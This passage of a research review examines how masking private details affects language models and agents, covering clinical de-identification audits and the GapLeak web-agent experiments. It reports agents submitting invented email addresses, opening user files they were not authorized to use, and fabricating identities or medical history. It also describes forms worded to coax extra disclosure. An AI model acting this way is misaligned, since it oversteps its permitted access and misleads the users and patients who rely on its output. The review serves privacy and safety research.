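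Deußer and colleagues also tried telling GPT-4o mini about the filter. At the top of the prompt, they wrote that the text was anonymized and added, "Some context may be missing; respond as accurately as possible." This made no consistent difference. The result is compatible with the finding by Chandradevan and colleagues that agents declined to answer far more often after a message that a search had found nothing. A notice can't restore a missing exchange rate; it can only encourage the model to decline. This one included an instruction to answer, and the tests mostly give no credit for declining. The placeholders had also already made the filtering visible.

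### Problems with the filter and the scoring

The filter in the eleven-benchmark study masked many words that identify nobody, including "Earth", "Sun" and the exchange rates. In a MedQA question about an infertile man, it hid three of the four answer options, which were types of protein, and replaced "his wife" with an invented name, Azalea Kahler. A more careful filter would probably have reduced performance less. But commercial and clinical filters also over-redact, so the study's results may be similar to what a hospital would get.

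The scoring is a bigger worry. In the protein question, the answer key lists option C, yet the paper records option A as correct after masking. In a question about gravity on Mars, the model chose the right option both times but scored 0 when it wrote the option out and 1 when it gave only the letter. Teuken-7B scored 0.00 on the science benchmark, and Gemma-2-27B scored 0.00 on HellaSwag, a four-option test. Random guessing would score about 0.25, so the scoring software probably failed to read their answers.

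Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 therefore mean little. The drop on RGB is much too large and consistent to be random noise, but part of it could be a systematic error. If a model writes a placeholder in the wrong form, the software can't restore the original text and marks the answer wrong. Models do make such mistakes. When the filter hid "Europe" in a question about which European country has the most Nobel laureates, the model answered with a placeholder it had made up.

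*The Text Beside the Image* (2026) gives an extreme example of a misleading measurement. A name-recognition program's agreement with its output on the original text was 0.611 when surrogates replaced the names and 0.004 when placeholders did. Most of the difference arose because the program never counts "[PERSON]" as a name.

### When the task needs the missing detail

In *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models*, Pal, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) replaced names, places, dates and similar details with unnumbered tags such as [NAME]. Performance fell by about 1–5% on judging sentiment and on entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), but by over 25% on comprehension questions.

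The sentiment test used film reviews. The filter altered more than 80% of them, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell only from 95.8% to 95.5%, since a reader can tell that a review is hostile without knowing the director's name. On DROP, where the model must find facts in a passage and do calculations with them, its score fell from 92.1% to 54.2%. Claude's loss was smaller on SQuAD, another comprehension test, where the model copies the answer out of a passage. Claude lost 12% of its score on that test, and GPT-4o lost 25%.

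Pal and colleagues then repeated the worst-affected tests with the filter switched off for the details that each task needed. On questions about dates, for example, they masked names but left the dates alone. Most of the loss disappeared:

| Test | Original | Everything masked | Needed details left visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (DROP) | 92.1% | 54.2% | 79.3% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 96.9% | 44.6% | 90.1% |
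| Working out dates | 92.8% | 40.6% | 86.3% |
| Following seven friends who swap books | 100.0% | 4.8% | 93.0% |

The researchers chose the exceptions by hand, knowing the questions in each test. A hospital's filter would have to select the exceptions again for every task.

The book-swapping result also shows how an accuracy score can mislead. Each question has seven options, so random guessing would score about 14%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4.8%) and GPT-4o (0%) probably scored below that because they often declined to answer. In an example from Pal and colleagues, both models point out that the names are missing and give no answer. Mistral 7B instead invented identities for the masked people and reasoned about those. It had the highest score of the three, 12.8%, but an agent that behaved this way would be the most dangerous.

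Other work supports the idea that anonymization only slightly reduces performance on tasks that depend on the whole text. Saha and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, using case documents that contained an average of 86 private details. The best classifier scored 0.86 on the original documents and 0.84–0.86 on redacted ones, depending on the type of redaction marker. The gap was about the same for the documents with the most redactions.

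Training on filtered text can help a model handle the markers that filtering leaves, but it can't supply the missing facts. When Pal and colleagues trained a small model, BART, on ordinary text and tested it on redacted text, its accuracy at spotting duplicate questions dropped from 90.4% to 83.8%. Training it on redacted text raised accuracy to 88.5%. On SQuAD, redaction lowered the model's score from 74.9 to 60.2, and training on redacted text lowered it further, to 57.7.

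Masking might also lower a score just because the model can no longer recall a memorised answer. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, largely ruled this out by using company earnings calls held after the model's training data ended. GPT-4o-mini read each call and estimated the chance that the company's credit rating would fall within a year. Its estimates were better with the original text than with the anonymized text, as were those of GPT-4o and o3-mini. Most of the useful information was in the numbers and the names of companies and executives.

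Wu and colleagues also traced the source of the loss. About 41% of it came from the model losing a piece of evidence or citing a different passage. The other 59% came from the model citing the same passage but judging its risk differently. Their example is a layoff of 10,000 people, which looks like bad news at a failing retailer but like discipline at a profitable technology company, even though the two announcements are identical after masking.

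### Do more capable models lose more?

The more capable models lost the most points. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B each lost about 0.07 on average, and Teuken-7B lost 0.02. Deußer and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models rely more on specific names. But Teuken-7B started at 0.28 and had much less to lose. As a share of the original score, the losses range only from 8% for Teuken-7B to 11% for GPT-4o mini. Without RGB, the four stronger models each lose about 4–5%, with no clear order by ability.

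The results from Pal and colleagues don't show that more capable models rely more on names either. On the school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 54% of its score, GPT-4o 56% and the much weaker Mistral 7B 58%. Mistral 7B also lost the most on SQuAD.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer tests are scarce. The most useful is *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which compared Gemini 3 Flash, a fast model from late 2025, with the small Qwen3-4B, both working as agents behind a pattern-based filter. With the strictest privacy setting, Gemini's success rate on airline customer service fell from 88.7% to 66.7%, while Qwen's fell only from 49.3% to 46.0%. This result appears to support the claim strongly, but on retail customer service Gemini fell from 59.6% to 28.4% and Qwen from 37.7% to 12.0%, so the weaker model lost a larger share of its successes (68% against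 52%). The filter also protected users poorly, letting through about half of the private details in both settings.

Better models lose more points on anonymized text, mainly because their scores start higher. There is little evidence that they depend more on the masked details, and none of these comparisons includes the strongest models of 2026.

### Searching for the smallest disclosure

The tests so far apply a fixed filter and measure the damage. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, worked in the other direction and looked for the least information that still produces an acceptable answer. Their method gives each sensitive detail in a prompt one of three treatments: keep it, make it vaguer or remove it. The search works as follows:

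1. Test each detail separately. If the answer fails both when the detail is vaguer and when it is gone, keep the detail.
2. Apply the most protective treatment allowed to everything else.
3. If the answer fails, relax one detail by one step and try again, always testing the most private remaining version first.
4. Stop at the first version that passes.

For multiple-choice questions, a version of the prompt passes if the model answers correctly all five times. For open-ended requests, software puts the masked details back, and GPT-4o then compares the new answer with the answer to the original prompt.

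On open-ended requests, the search could remove 85.7% of sensitive details and make another 8.6% vaguer with GPT-5 still passing. For the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B, it could remove only 19.3%. On multiple-choice questions from medicine and law, it could remove 97.1% of the details for GPT-5. These results suggest that better models handle filtering better, the opposite of what Deußer and colleagues concluded.

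Deußer and colleagues masked everything their filter found, including details needed to answer the question, while Zhou and colleagues kept those details and counted how many of the others a model could do without. A capable model may well cope better than a weaker one when irrelevant details are missing, but do no better when a necessary detail is missing.

Zhou and colleagues' figures are also probably too optimistic. They kept only multiple-choice questions that all nine of their models, including Qwen2.5-0.5B, answered correctly every time. Questions that easy may contain many redundant clues, or the models may have seen them in training. On open-ended requests, the search can try many versions and stops at the first one that GPT-4o accepts, so each mistaken pass inflates the result. The result also depends on the pass mark, because an acceptable answer can still be noticeably worse than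 the answer to the original prompt. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a judge model compared a small model's answers to 50 prompts before and after redaction, and it chose the answer to the original prompt 78% of the time.

A hospital couldn't use the search as a live filter. Checking whether a shortened prompt works requires either the model's answer to the full prompt or an answer key. There is no key for a new patient, so the model would have to read the whole chart first, which the filter is supposed to prevent.

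The alternative is to predict which details matter before sending anything. When Zhou and colleagues asked the models to do this in a single step, the models did it badly. They most often erred by disclosing more than GPT-5 needed according to the search, and nearly every prediction on the medical questions disclosed too much. They tended to make a detail vaguer when they could have removed it, even though they had been told that removal protects more. Some predictions hid more than the search had and spoiled the answer. For an agent handling Keller's discharge, disclosing too much would expose private details for no benefit, and hiding too much could conceal the detox.

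## Audits of what de-identification removes from medical notes

In an audit, researchers compare each note before and after filtering and count the clinical facts that were removed. Benchmark scores instead measure how filtering changes a model's answers. Most of these audits cover tools that prepare records for research, but a hospital could use the same tools to filter the notes an agent reads.

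### Clinical facts that look like identifiers

De-identification tools look for names, places, dates and numbers, which are all common in medical notes. Tu, Klein-Geltink and colleagues (2010), in *De-identification of primary care electronic medical records free-text data in Ontario, Canada*, adapted an open-source tool to family doctors' records and examined how it could make errors. The terms "Parkinson's disease" and "Apgar score", a check of a newborn's health, both contain surnames. G2P1A1, shorthand for a patient's pregnancy history, has the same letter-and-digit pattern as a Canadian postal code. The tool also removed the phrase "fitness to drive" because it matched "drive" as part of a street address.

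Diseases named after people, the standard example of this problem, accounted for little of it. Adding 600 of them to the tool's list of protected terms left its precision at 71.5%. A "do not remove" list of drugs, body parts and common clinical words raised precision from 72.7% to 91.3% but lowered recall from 92.6% to 88.3%. The list also included countries, since travel and ethnicity can matter to a diagnosis.

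*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on notes from a children's cancer service. The six largest groups of false positives, meaning text wrongly flagged as protected health information (PHI), were clock times, lab results and vital signs, drug doses, ages under 90, relationship words and clinical abbreviations.

An invented note shows how such losses could change a decision: "Peter Lowe, 71, has Parkinson's disease and a Starr-Edwards heart valve, and takes Coumadin. Flew home from Ghana on 2 May. Fever and vomiting since 12 May."

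| Detail | Why a filter might remove it | What the agent might then do |
|---|---|---|
| 71 | The filter removes all ages | Misjudge kidney function, which the usual formula estimates partly from age, and order too much of an antibiotic |
| Parkinson's disease | Contains a surname | Treat the vomiting with metoclopramide, which can make Parkinson's worse |
| Starr-Edwards valve | Looks like a double surname | Overlook a possible infection of the artificial valve |
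| Coumadin | Is a capitalised word that the filter doesn't know | Order an antibiotic that can cause serious bleeding in someone on this blood thinner |
| Ghana | Is a place | Fail to test for malaria |
| 2 May and 12 May | Are dates tied to a patient | Assume the trip was years ago and dismiss malaria |

Of everything in the note, only Lowe's name and the two dates are on HIPAA's Safe Harbor list.

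A clinical fact can itself identify a patient. *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* (Miranda, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used hospital notes in which rare diseases and their treatments were two of the categories to remove, presumably because so few people have them. A single phrase can also contain both identifying and medical information, for example "Dayton Methadone Clinic". The annotators for *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) therefore marked medical words inside identifying phrases separately, and left those words out of the core list of text that a tool has to remove.

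### How much clinical information the tools remove

For a long time, few studies measured how much clinical information de-identification removes. A 2010 review, *Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record*, found that none of the studies it covered had examined how de-identification affects later information extraction. Fifteen years later, Aghakasiri and colleagues compared eight papers on de-identification with language models, and knew of only one other study, by Pissarra and colleagues, that had measured this loss.

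The papers were hard to compare even on basic performance. GPT-4, prompted without examples, had an accuracy of 0.41 in one paper and 0.99 in three others. Two papers reported only accuracy, which is not very informative when identifiers are rare. In the discharge summaries that Aghakasiri and colleagues used for their own tests, a filter that removed nothing would have been about 95% accurate.

For their audit, they drew 500 false positives at random from each tool's output. A computer scientist and a physician judged whether each one changed clinical information, as removing "stop" from "stop smoking" does. Physicians then graded the clinical changes as high-severity if they could affect diagnosis or treatment, and low-severity otherwise. The table combines these grades with each tool's total number of false positives to estimate the losses per document.

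| Documents | Tool | False positives per document | Clinically relevant | High-severity | High-severity losses per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral letters | Deidentify (modified) | 91 | 4% | 3% | 2.7 |
| Referral letters | ClinicalBERT + Presidio | 145 | 3% | 2% | 2.9 |
| Referral letters | Llama 3.3 | 12 | 18% | 13% | 1.6 |
| Discharge summaries | Deidentify | 16 | 89% | 77% | 12.1 |
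| Discharge summaries | ClinicalBERT | 8 | 53% | 44% | 3.6 |
| Discharge summaries | Llama 3.3 | 25 | 50% | 39% | 9.8 |

Aghakasiri and colleagues report that Llama 3.3 had the most clinically relevant errors on the referral letters, at 89 out of 500. But it made so few errors in total that it probably did the least clinical damage per letter. The other tools' percentages look low because most of their false positives were details of doctors and clinics, which the scoring counted as errors. The ranking on the letters is uncertain because one estimate rests on only ten high-severity cases. The losses are also counted in tokens, so one lost phrase can count as several losses.

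Other audits report much smaller percentages because they count losses as a share of all the clinical content, not of the errors. *Morpheus* (2026), an evaluation of a Greek de-identification tool, found that the tool altered 2.8% of a set of clinical details that should survive filtering. It cites an earlier study by Meystre and colleagues in which the removed text overlapped, fully or partly, with about 2.6% of the clinical information. The two kinds of result are compatible because most of a note survives, but a large share of what a filter removes by mistake can be important.

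### A metric for lost clinical information

Physicians can't grade every filtered note, so researchers want an automatic measure. Pissarra and colleagues used a model that predicts diagnosis codes from a note, and checked whether its predictions changed after filtering. This check misses when filtering removes a drug dose or the patient's job, because neither usually changes the diagnosis code.

Aghakasiri and colleagues proposed a replacement called CIRE (Clinical Information Retention Evaluation). Software aligns the original note with the filtered one and cuts both into pieces of 20 tokens. Llama 3.3 then checks each pair to see whether the filter altered any clinically meaningful information. The score is the share of pairs without such a change.

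CIRE was checked against human labels on 20 notes that weren't used to develop its prompt. Its correlation with the human scores, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.78 on referral letters and 0.40 on discharge summaries. The older measure's correlations were −0.34 and 0.04. CIRE was less reliable on individual passages. It missed 36 of 89 real changes in referral letters. On discharge summaries filtered by Llama 3.3, it found eight of ten real changes but raised 64 false alarms.

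CIRE can also miss losses that matter for Ruth Keller, because its prompt classes every date except the year of birth as clinically irrelevant. A filter that removed only the dates of her detox and hip fracture would get a perfect score despite hiding the three-week interval. CIRE ignores severity as well, so it gives a lost drug allergy the same weight as a lost detail about an old sprain.

A follow-up paper, *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026), compared 14 tools on accuracy, retention and speed. The table shows five of them.

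| Tool | Precision | Recall | Retention (CIRE) | Words per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, fine-tuned | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2,446 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 423 |
| Llama 70B, prompted | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 10 |
| pyDeid, rule-based | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 4,490 |
| Presidio | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 4,931 |

The largest models were too slow for most live uses. Llama 70B took about two minutes per discharge summary, while ClinicalBERT took about half a second. ClinicalBERT was also more accurate, but the comparison favoured it because it was trained on 1,000 summaries from the same database as the test, while the researchers tuned Llama 70B's prompt on only five. ClinicalBERT could do much worse at another hospital.

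Precision was a poor predictor of clinical loss. Presidio and pyDeid had similar precision, and Presidio's figures imply that it removed less than twice as much harmless text as pyDeid, but it altered the clinical meaning of roughly ten times as many passages. The other 13 tools all scored 0.98 or 0.99 on retention, so CIRE hardly distinguishes between them.

### Deleted text and invented text

A language model that filters a note usually writes out the whole note again, so it can add text that wasn't in the original. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) tested four specialised tools and five general-purpose language models on 3,650 records from Oxford hospitals. Two clinicians marked the identifiers in every record by hand, and their agreed version was the reference for scoring. The researchers also read 50 outputs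 from each model and setting to look for invented text.

| Who or what removed the identifiers | Recall | Precision | Invented text in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clinician | 98.6% | 96.7% | Not applicable |
| Microsoft Azure's de-identification service | 95.0% | 92.8% | None |
| AnonCAT, fine-tuned | 85.0% | 97.8% | None |
| GPT-4 | 92.4% | 87.4% | None |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.7% | 85.6% | None |
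| Phi-3-mini | 90.4% | 29.7% | Only when the prompt had fewer than ten examples |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.0% | 7.7% | Yes |
| Gemma-7B | 90.5% | 2.1% | In every output |

Phi-3 and Llama-3-8B mostly added remarks about the task or long strings of punctuation. Gemma invented a doctor's appointment for the next day and medical history, including a "prior trauma-related injury sustained one month back". GPT-4 invented nothing in the 50 outputs sampled, but its true rate of invention could still be as high as about 6%.

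Llama-3-8B's precision is probably misleading. It implies that the model removed nearly half of the harmless words, but its outputs differed from the originals by only about 71 characters per record, about as much as the clinicians' versions did. Some of the errors may therefore come from the scoring, although the researchers did see the model remove diagnoses and symptoms. All five language models were available by mid-2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

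Deletion and invention lead to different mistakes. If a filter deletes Lowe's Parkinson's disease, the agent lacks the information it needs to avoid metoclopramide. Inserting a penicillin allergy gives the agent a specific but false reason to withhold a drug that Lowe may need.

Invented text is easier to notice for a reader who has the original note, as it was for the AI judges that Fox and colleagues tested. But an agent behind a filter has only the filtered note, and the doctor who checks its work may have only that too. For them, a marked deletion is the easiest error to notice, and stray punctuation is also obvious. A plausible invented sentence about last month's injury is probably the hardest, because it leaves neither a blank nor a break in the text. People may not be very alert to such damage anyway. In *Utility Preservation of Clinical Text After De Identification* (2024), a Swedish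 study, human evaluators were less sensitive to the errors de-identification introduces than the researchers had expected.

Invented text is easy to prevent. A tool that only marks which words to remove can't add any, and Kuo and colleagues found no invented text from the four specialised tools. Zambare and colleagues used their smaller Llama models this way, to label words rather than rewrite notes. Palacios and colleagues found that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes added commentary or condensed the text when it rewrote notes it had already filtered once. They eliminated this failure by asking for a structured list of replacements instead.

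### Removing too much and too little at once

All these counts depend on human labels, which contain errors. For the children's cancer notes, three trained annotators marked 5,322 identifiers in 100 notes. With a prompt based on the HIPAA list, Sonnet 4.6 caught 96.0% of them, with 679 false positives. Of the 211 identifiers it missed, 61 were names with only a local meaning, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital or the name of a building.

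The annotators had missed many of these names too. The models removed 414 items that weren't in the answer key. An expert reviewed 49 of them and found that all were real identifiers. Palacios and colleagues then corrected the labels on the ten notes with the largest disagreements, which added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. Sonnet's recall on those ten notes dropped from 97.2% to 84.7%, although its output was no worse. The drop would probably be smaller across all 100 notes, since the researchers picked the ten for their disagreements.

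Some of the apparent over-redaction was therefore correct. In the audit by Aghakasiri and colleagues, 23 of Llama 3.3's 500 false positives on the referral letters were also identifiers that people had overlooked. But label errors can't explain most of the over-redaction. On the cancer notes, DeepSeek V3.2 had 2,264 false positives and Kimi K2.5 had 3,251, compared with 414 disputed items.

A filter can thus hide a drug dose and leak the name of the hospital in the same note. In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of error when they tested four language models on 1,381 notes from Stanford. Between a third and a half of the text the models labelled as hospital names was something else, and the models missed at least a third of the locations.

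Instructions that help a model catch more identifiers can also lead it to remove more clinical text. When Palacios and colleagues told Sonnet 4.6 which kinds of local name to remove, it caught 48 of the 61 it had missed. Its precision fell from 88.1% to 80.7%, partly because it removed more clinical text and partly because the original labels omitted many local names. Adding examples of what to leave alone, such as doses and lab values, raised precision to 82.9% and lowered recall by 0.6 points. The researchers wrote both sets of instructions after studying errors on these same notes, so the gains might be smaller on other notes.

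Palacios and colleagues treat recall as the main measure of safety and write that over-redaction "only degrades data utility". That approach suits research data, but when an agent is choosing a dose, over-redaction is also a safety problem, and *Morpheus* classes it as one.

### Leakage against accuracy in Dutch intensive care notes

Miranda and colleagues filtered 102 notes from Dutch intensive care patients in several ways to study the trade-off between privacy and usefulness. They measured how much identifying text remained and trained models on the filtered notes for two tasks. The first was to label drugs and disorders. The second was to tell whether a drug had caused a disorder or was given to treat it, which a prescriber also needs to know.

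Some of the filters used differential privacy, a mathematical method that adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single record. These filters added noise by replacing words with others close in meaning. Lowering a setting called epsilon adds more noise and strengthens the privacy guarantee. The table gives scores out of 1.

| Filter applied to the training notes | Labelling drugs and disorders | Side effect or reason for treatment? |
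|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Name-recognition software | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Language model | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Best result with differential privacy | 0.51 | 0.33 |

Only using a language model and then adding random noise kept leakage below 10%, and the models trained on those notes did poorly at both tasks. The best scores with noise came at an epsilon of 512, although Miranda and colleagues acknowledge that the privacy guarantee becomes weak above about 10. At an epsilon of 8, the best score for labelling drugs and disorders was 0.19. Too few labelled pairs of drugs and disorders remained to train the other model.

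Filtering with a language model alone left many identifying details in the notes. GPT-4o, which leaked the least of the five language models, missed 310 of 879 identifying items and wrongly removed 4,848 harmless ones. Models trained on its output still performed nearly as well as those trained on the original notes. One likely reason is that the training notes were filtered but the test notes were not.

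### Why filtering can be harmless in training and harmful in a chart

The strongest evidence that filtering does little damage comes from Swedish research. In *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models*, Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis replaced identifiers with realistic surrogates both in the clinical text from which the models learned medical language and in the labelled examples used to train them for five clinical tasks. They ran many statistical tests and found minimal harm to performance. *Utility Preservation of Clinical Text After De Identification* likewise found no harm to the usefulness of Swedish notes for language software.

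These are good reasons to train models on pseudonymized notes, but much weaker reasons to have an agent treat a patient from one. A model can learn what dates look like and where they appear just as well from surrogate dates as from real ones, but an agent that reads the surrogate in Keller's chart will calculate the wrong interval. The consequences of an error also differ. *Morpheus* describes a tool for extracting research data, and in that setting a wrong removal means a missing or unusable data point.

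Training also averages over many notes. Suppose a filter alters 2.8% of clinical facts, as the Greek tool did. If 1,000 training notes mention Parkinson's disease, about 972 mentions remain, which is plenty for a model to learn from. The other 28 patients would each have a chart with no mention of the disease. If a chart contains 30 facts that matter and the errors are independent, 57% of charts will lose at least one. If the errors cluster in certain notes, fewer charts will be affected, but each will lose more facts.

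## Experiments with agents that lack a required detail

An audit can show which facts a filter removed from a chart, but an agent reading the chart still has to deal with the missing facts. In their GapLeak experiments, Cheong and colleagues tested how web agents do this by giving them forms to fill in and withholding one detail that each form asked for.

### How the GapLeak experiments worked

The experiments distinguish the sources an agent is authorized to use from the sources it can reach. A customer who wants to return a product might give an agent the item's name, the purchase date and the reason for the return. The agent is logged in to the customer's account, so it can also reach past orders, saved addresses and billing records that the customer never offered. If the return form requires an order number, the agent can find it only in records it has no permission to use.

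The researchers built four scenarios around invented users: a job application, a product return, a travel booking and a medical intake form. In the medical scenario, the unauthorized files included the patient's medical history, medication list and family contacts.

Each form came in two versions with the same required fields. The ordinary version had optional fields but didn't encourage the agent to fill them in. The manipulated version suggested that extra details would be useful, as in this note about insurance records: "If coverage context might avoid another pass, add the useful parts." The imagined attacker is a website operator who wants more data than the task needs. The operator can change the wording of the form but can't give the agent hidden instructions.

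The agents worked under five information conditions:

1. all the user's files and no summary
2. a short summary that lacked one detail the form asked for
3. the same summary with the detail included
4. the incomplete summary, plus advice to avoid sensitive sources
5. the incomplete summary, plus explicit rules about which sources to use and which fields to fill in

GapLeak is the combination of the incomplete summary and the manipulated form. The agent could still open the user's other files in every condition.

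The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They ran on three agent frameworks, software that lets a model read and click on web pages. BrowserUse controls its own browser, DoBrowser is a Chrome extension, and Agent-E divides the work between a planner and a navigator. Each of the 16 pairings of model and framework ran ten times in each scenario, for 640 runs per condition.

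### Invented email addresses and unauthorized searches

The job application asked for an email address that the summary lacked. On BrowserUse, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted a made-up address in every run. They disclosed nothing sensitive, but every application failed because the address was wrong. Once the summary included the address, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded every time. The experiment compared each address with the correct one, but a real job site couldn't do this, so an applicant might discover the mistake only when no reply came.

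In the product return and medical intake scenarios, agents more often went looking for the missing detail. In the medical scenario, GPT-5.4 opened 16.7% of the sensitive sources when its summary was complete and 58.3% when the summary lacked a required detail. In the returns scenario, the share opened rose from 22% to 46% for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 2% to 12% for Haiku 4.5. But Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 opened at least 74% of the sensitive pages in the returns scenario whether or not a detail was missing.

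Cheong and colleagues suggest that the format of the missing detail determines which fallback an agent chooses. Email addresses are easy to guess at because they follow a predictable pattern, while an order number or insurance ID is much harder to make up. This is plausible, but the scenarios also differed in other ways, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of the type of detail. A cleaner test would use one form and remove the email address in some runs and the insurance ID in others.

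If the explanation is right, Ruth Keller's agent might invent "no history of substance use" but look for the date Keller last took heroin, which is much harder to guess.

### What the headline percentages count

The paper reports an average unauthorized disclosure of about 37%. This is the average of two scores, 36.2% for the user's own information and 38.6% for information about other people, such as relatives and travel companions. It is not the share of runs in which an agent leaked something. Both scores include only the runs in which the agent completed the task.

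The score for the user's own information is itself an average of the share of sensitive categories that the agent disclosed and the same share weighted by how sensitive each category is. An agent that put billing details on the return form and disclosed nothing else would score about 26%, because billing is one of five categories and carries 5 of the 16 sensitivity points.

Another headline result is that explicit access rules lowered task success to 30%, while disclosure persisted in "77% of completed tasks". The correct figure for disclosure appears to be about 22%. Out of every 100 runs under these rules, about 30 succeeded, and about 7 of those disclosed something. The 77% seems to come from subtracting the 23.3% of all runs that succeeded without disclosing anything from 100%, but most of the remaining runs failed and so aren't completed tasks.

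The table repeats this calculation for the conditions with published averages. The middle three columns count runs out of every 100.

| Form and information | Completed | Completed, nothing disclosed | Completed, something disclosed | Share of completed tasks with a disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary form, all files | 62.0 | 29.7 | 32.3 | 52% |
| Manipulated form, complete summary | 59.1 | 31.1 | 28.0 | 47% |
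| Manipulated form, incomplete summary (GapLeak) | 41.1 | 10.3 | 30.8 | 75% |
| GapLeak with advice | 38.3 | 20.8 | 17.5 | 46% |
| GapLeak with explicit rules | 29.8 | 23.3 | 6.5 | 22% |

The paper also gives GapLeak's completion rate as 52.8% in one passage, which would raise the share of its completed tasks that included a disclosure to about 80%. At either completion rate, explicit rules prevented most disclosures, so they worked much better than a reader would conclude from the "77%" figure.

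The totals in the table show that removing one detail from the summary cut clean completions from 31 to 10 per 100 runs, but raised completions with a disclosure only from 28 to 31. The information gap mainly made it harder to finish the task without leaking. These results support a weaker claim than the one Cheong and colleagues make, which is that the gap is the primary driver of disclosure.

The drop in success under the explicit rules is also less worrying than it looks. The rules told agents to leave a field blank if they had no permitted source for it, and the scoring counted a blank required field as a failure. On the travel form, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 fell to 0% success because they entered placeholders such as "N/A". A hospital would much rather get an unfinished form than an invented allergy history. The study also assumed that the user wouldn't step in during the task, so it doesn't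 measure how well agents would do if they could ask the user for the missing detail.

### A check before submission

The researchers also tested a defence that lets the agent work freely and inspects the form just before submission. A separate model, GPT-5.5, compares each field with the user's summary and clears any optional field containing something the summary doesn't support. Required fields always pass, so that the check can't make the task fail.

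In 120 runs on BrowserUse with three models, the check cut the average score from 32.4% to 1.2% for the user's own information and from 43.9% to 1.4% for other people's information, which the paper reports as reductions of over 96%. Task success stayed at 65%, as the exemption for required fields guarantees.

Exempting required fields is also the check's main weakness. GPT-5.4 put the candidate's employer and job title in a required field about professional experience, and the check let them through. It would also let through an invented email address if that field was required. If a hospital used the same check, a fabricated "no history of substance use" would pass whenever the substance-use field was required.

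The check doesn't stop the agent from opening sensitive files either, so their contents still reach the model. Cheong and colleagues didn't test human approval at this stage, but they expect it to have the same problem, because the user would see a form that already seems complete.

### Doubts about the GapLeak results

The researchers designed the manipulated forms to elicit data, and the wording had a large effect even when no information was missing. When Sonnet 4.6 had all the user's files, its disclosure score on the return form was 2.6% with ordinary wording and 91.9% with manipulated wording. On ordinary forms with complete summaries, agents succeeded in 83.3% of runs and disclosed nothing unauthorized. The paper gives no results for ordinary forms with incomplete summaries, which is probably the most common situation in practice.

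Evidence from real websites is mixed. *SPILLage* (2026), a study of agents that share too much, gave three commercial web agents ten shopping tasks full of personal background. Brave's agent and ChatGPT Atlas disclosed nothing irrelevant, but Perplexity Comet sometimes pasted large parts of the user's conversation into a site's search box, including details of trauma and medication. The agents had the personal details and didn't need to look for them, so the study tests disclosure but not escalation.

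The missing detail in GapLeak was also absent from the user's summary from the start, not redacted, and the agent saw no marker. A marker could make an agent more careful, as it did in several of the tests of marked and silent gaps, but it could also cause new errors. *SlotGuard* (2026), a paper on hiding private data from coding agents, warns that an agent may mistake a placeholder for a missing value or copy it into a command.

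The travel scenario reversed the expected pattern. With the incomplete summary, Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models used only the summary and the calendar and left the optional fields blank. With the complete summary, the same models opened more sensitive sources and filled in the optional fields with payment details and other people's contact information. Cheong and colleagues think the missing detail made the agents reason more carefully about what to enter, and that the form's suggestions had more influence when nothing was missing. If so, leaving out a detail can sometimes protect privacy when the agent notices it is missing.

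Ten runs per combination is also a small number, so the results for any one model and scenario are less reliable than the averages over hundreds of runs. For example, Sonnet 4.6's disclosure score on the job form was 40.5% in the main experiment and 16.5% in the runs used to test the submission check, apparently under the same conditions.

### How often agents ask

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends that an agent missing a value required by a tool ask for that exact field, arguing that filling in a default makes a decision on the user's behalf. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes an agent completing a feedback form that required a comment about how a colleague could improve. The user hadn't supplied one, so the agent asked for it, entered the reply word for word and submitted the form. This single example doesn't show how often agents ask for missing details.

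Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, studied how agents ask for help more systematically. They added three to five obstacles, such as a missing value or two contradictory requirements, to each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions aimed at one of the obstacles. Agents almost never solved a task without asking.

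On the database tasks, GPT-5.4's questions covered 22.7% of the obstacles, and it solved 17.3% of the tasks, compared with 86.0% when it had all the information from the start. Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61.2% of the obstacles, and it solved 39.3% of the tasks. On the programming tasks, no model's questions covered more than 36.2% of the obstacles. A task counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three tries.

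Newer models do much better on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. On its leaderboard in December 2026, GPT-5.4 scored about 10, GPT-6 Astra 65, Claude Fable 5.2 77 and Muse Wonder 1.0 80, where scores are apparently the percentage of tasks solved. GPT-5.4 was one of the stronger models in the GapLeak experiments, so repeating them with late-2026 models could produce quite different results.

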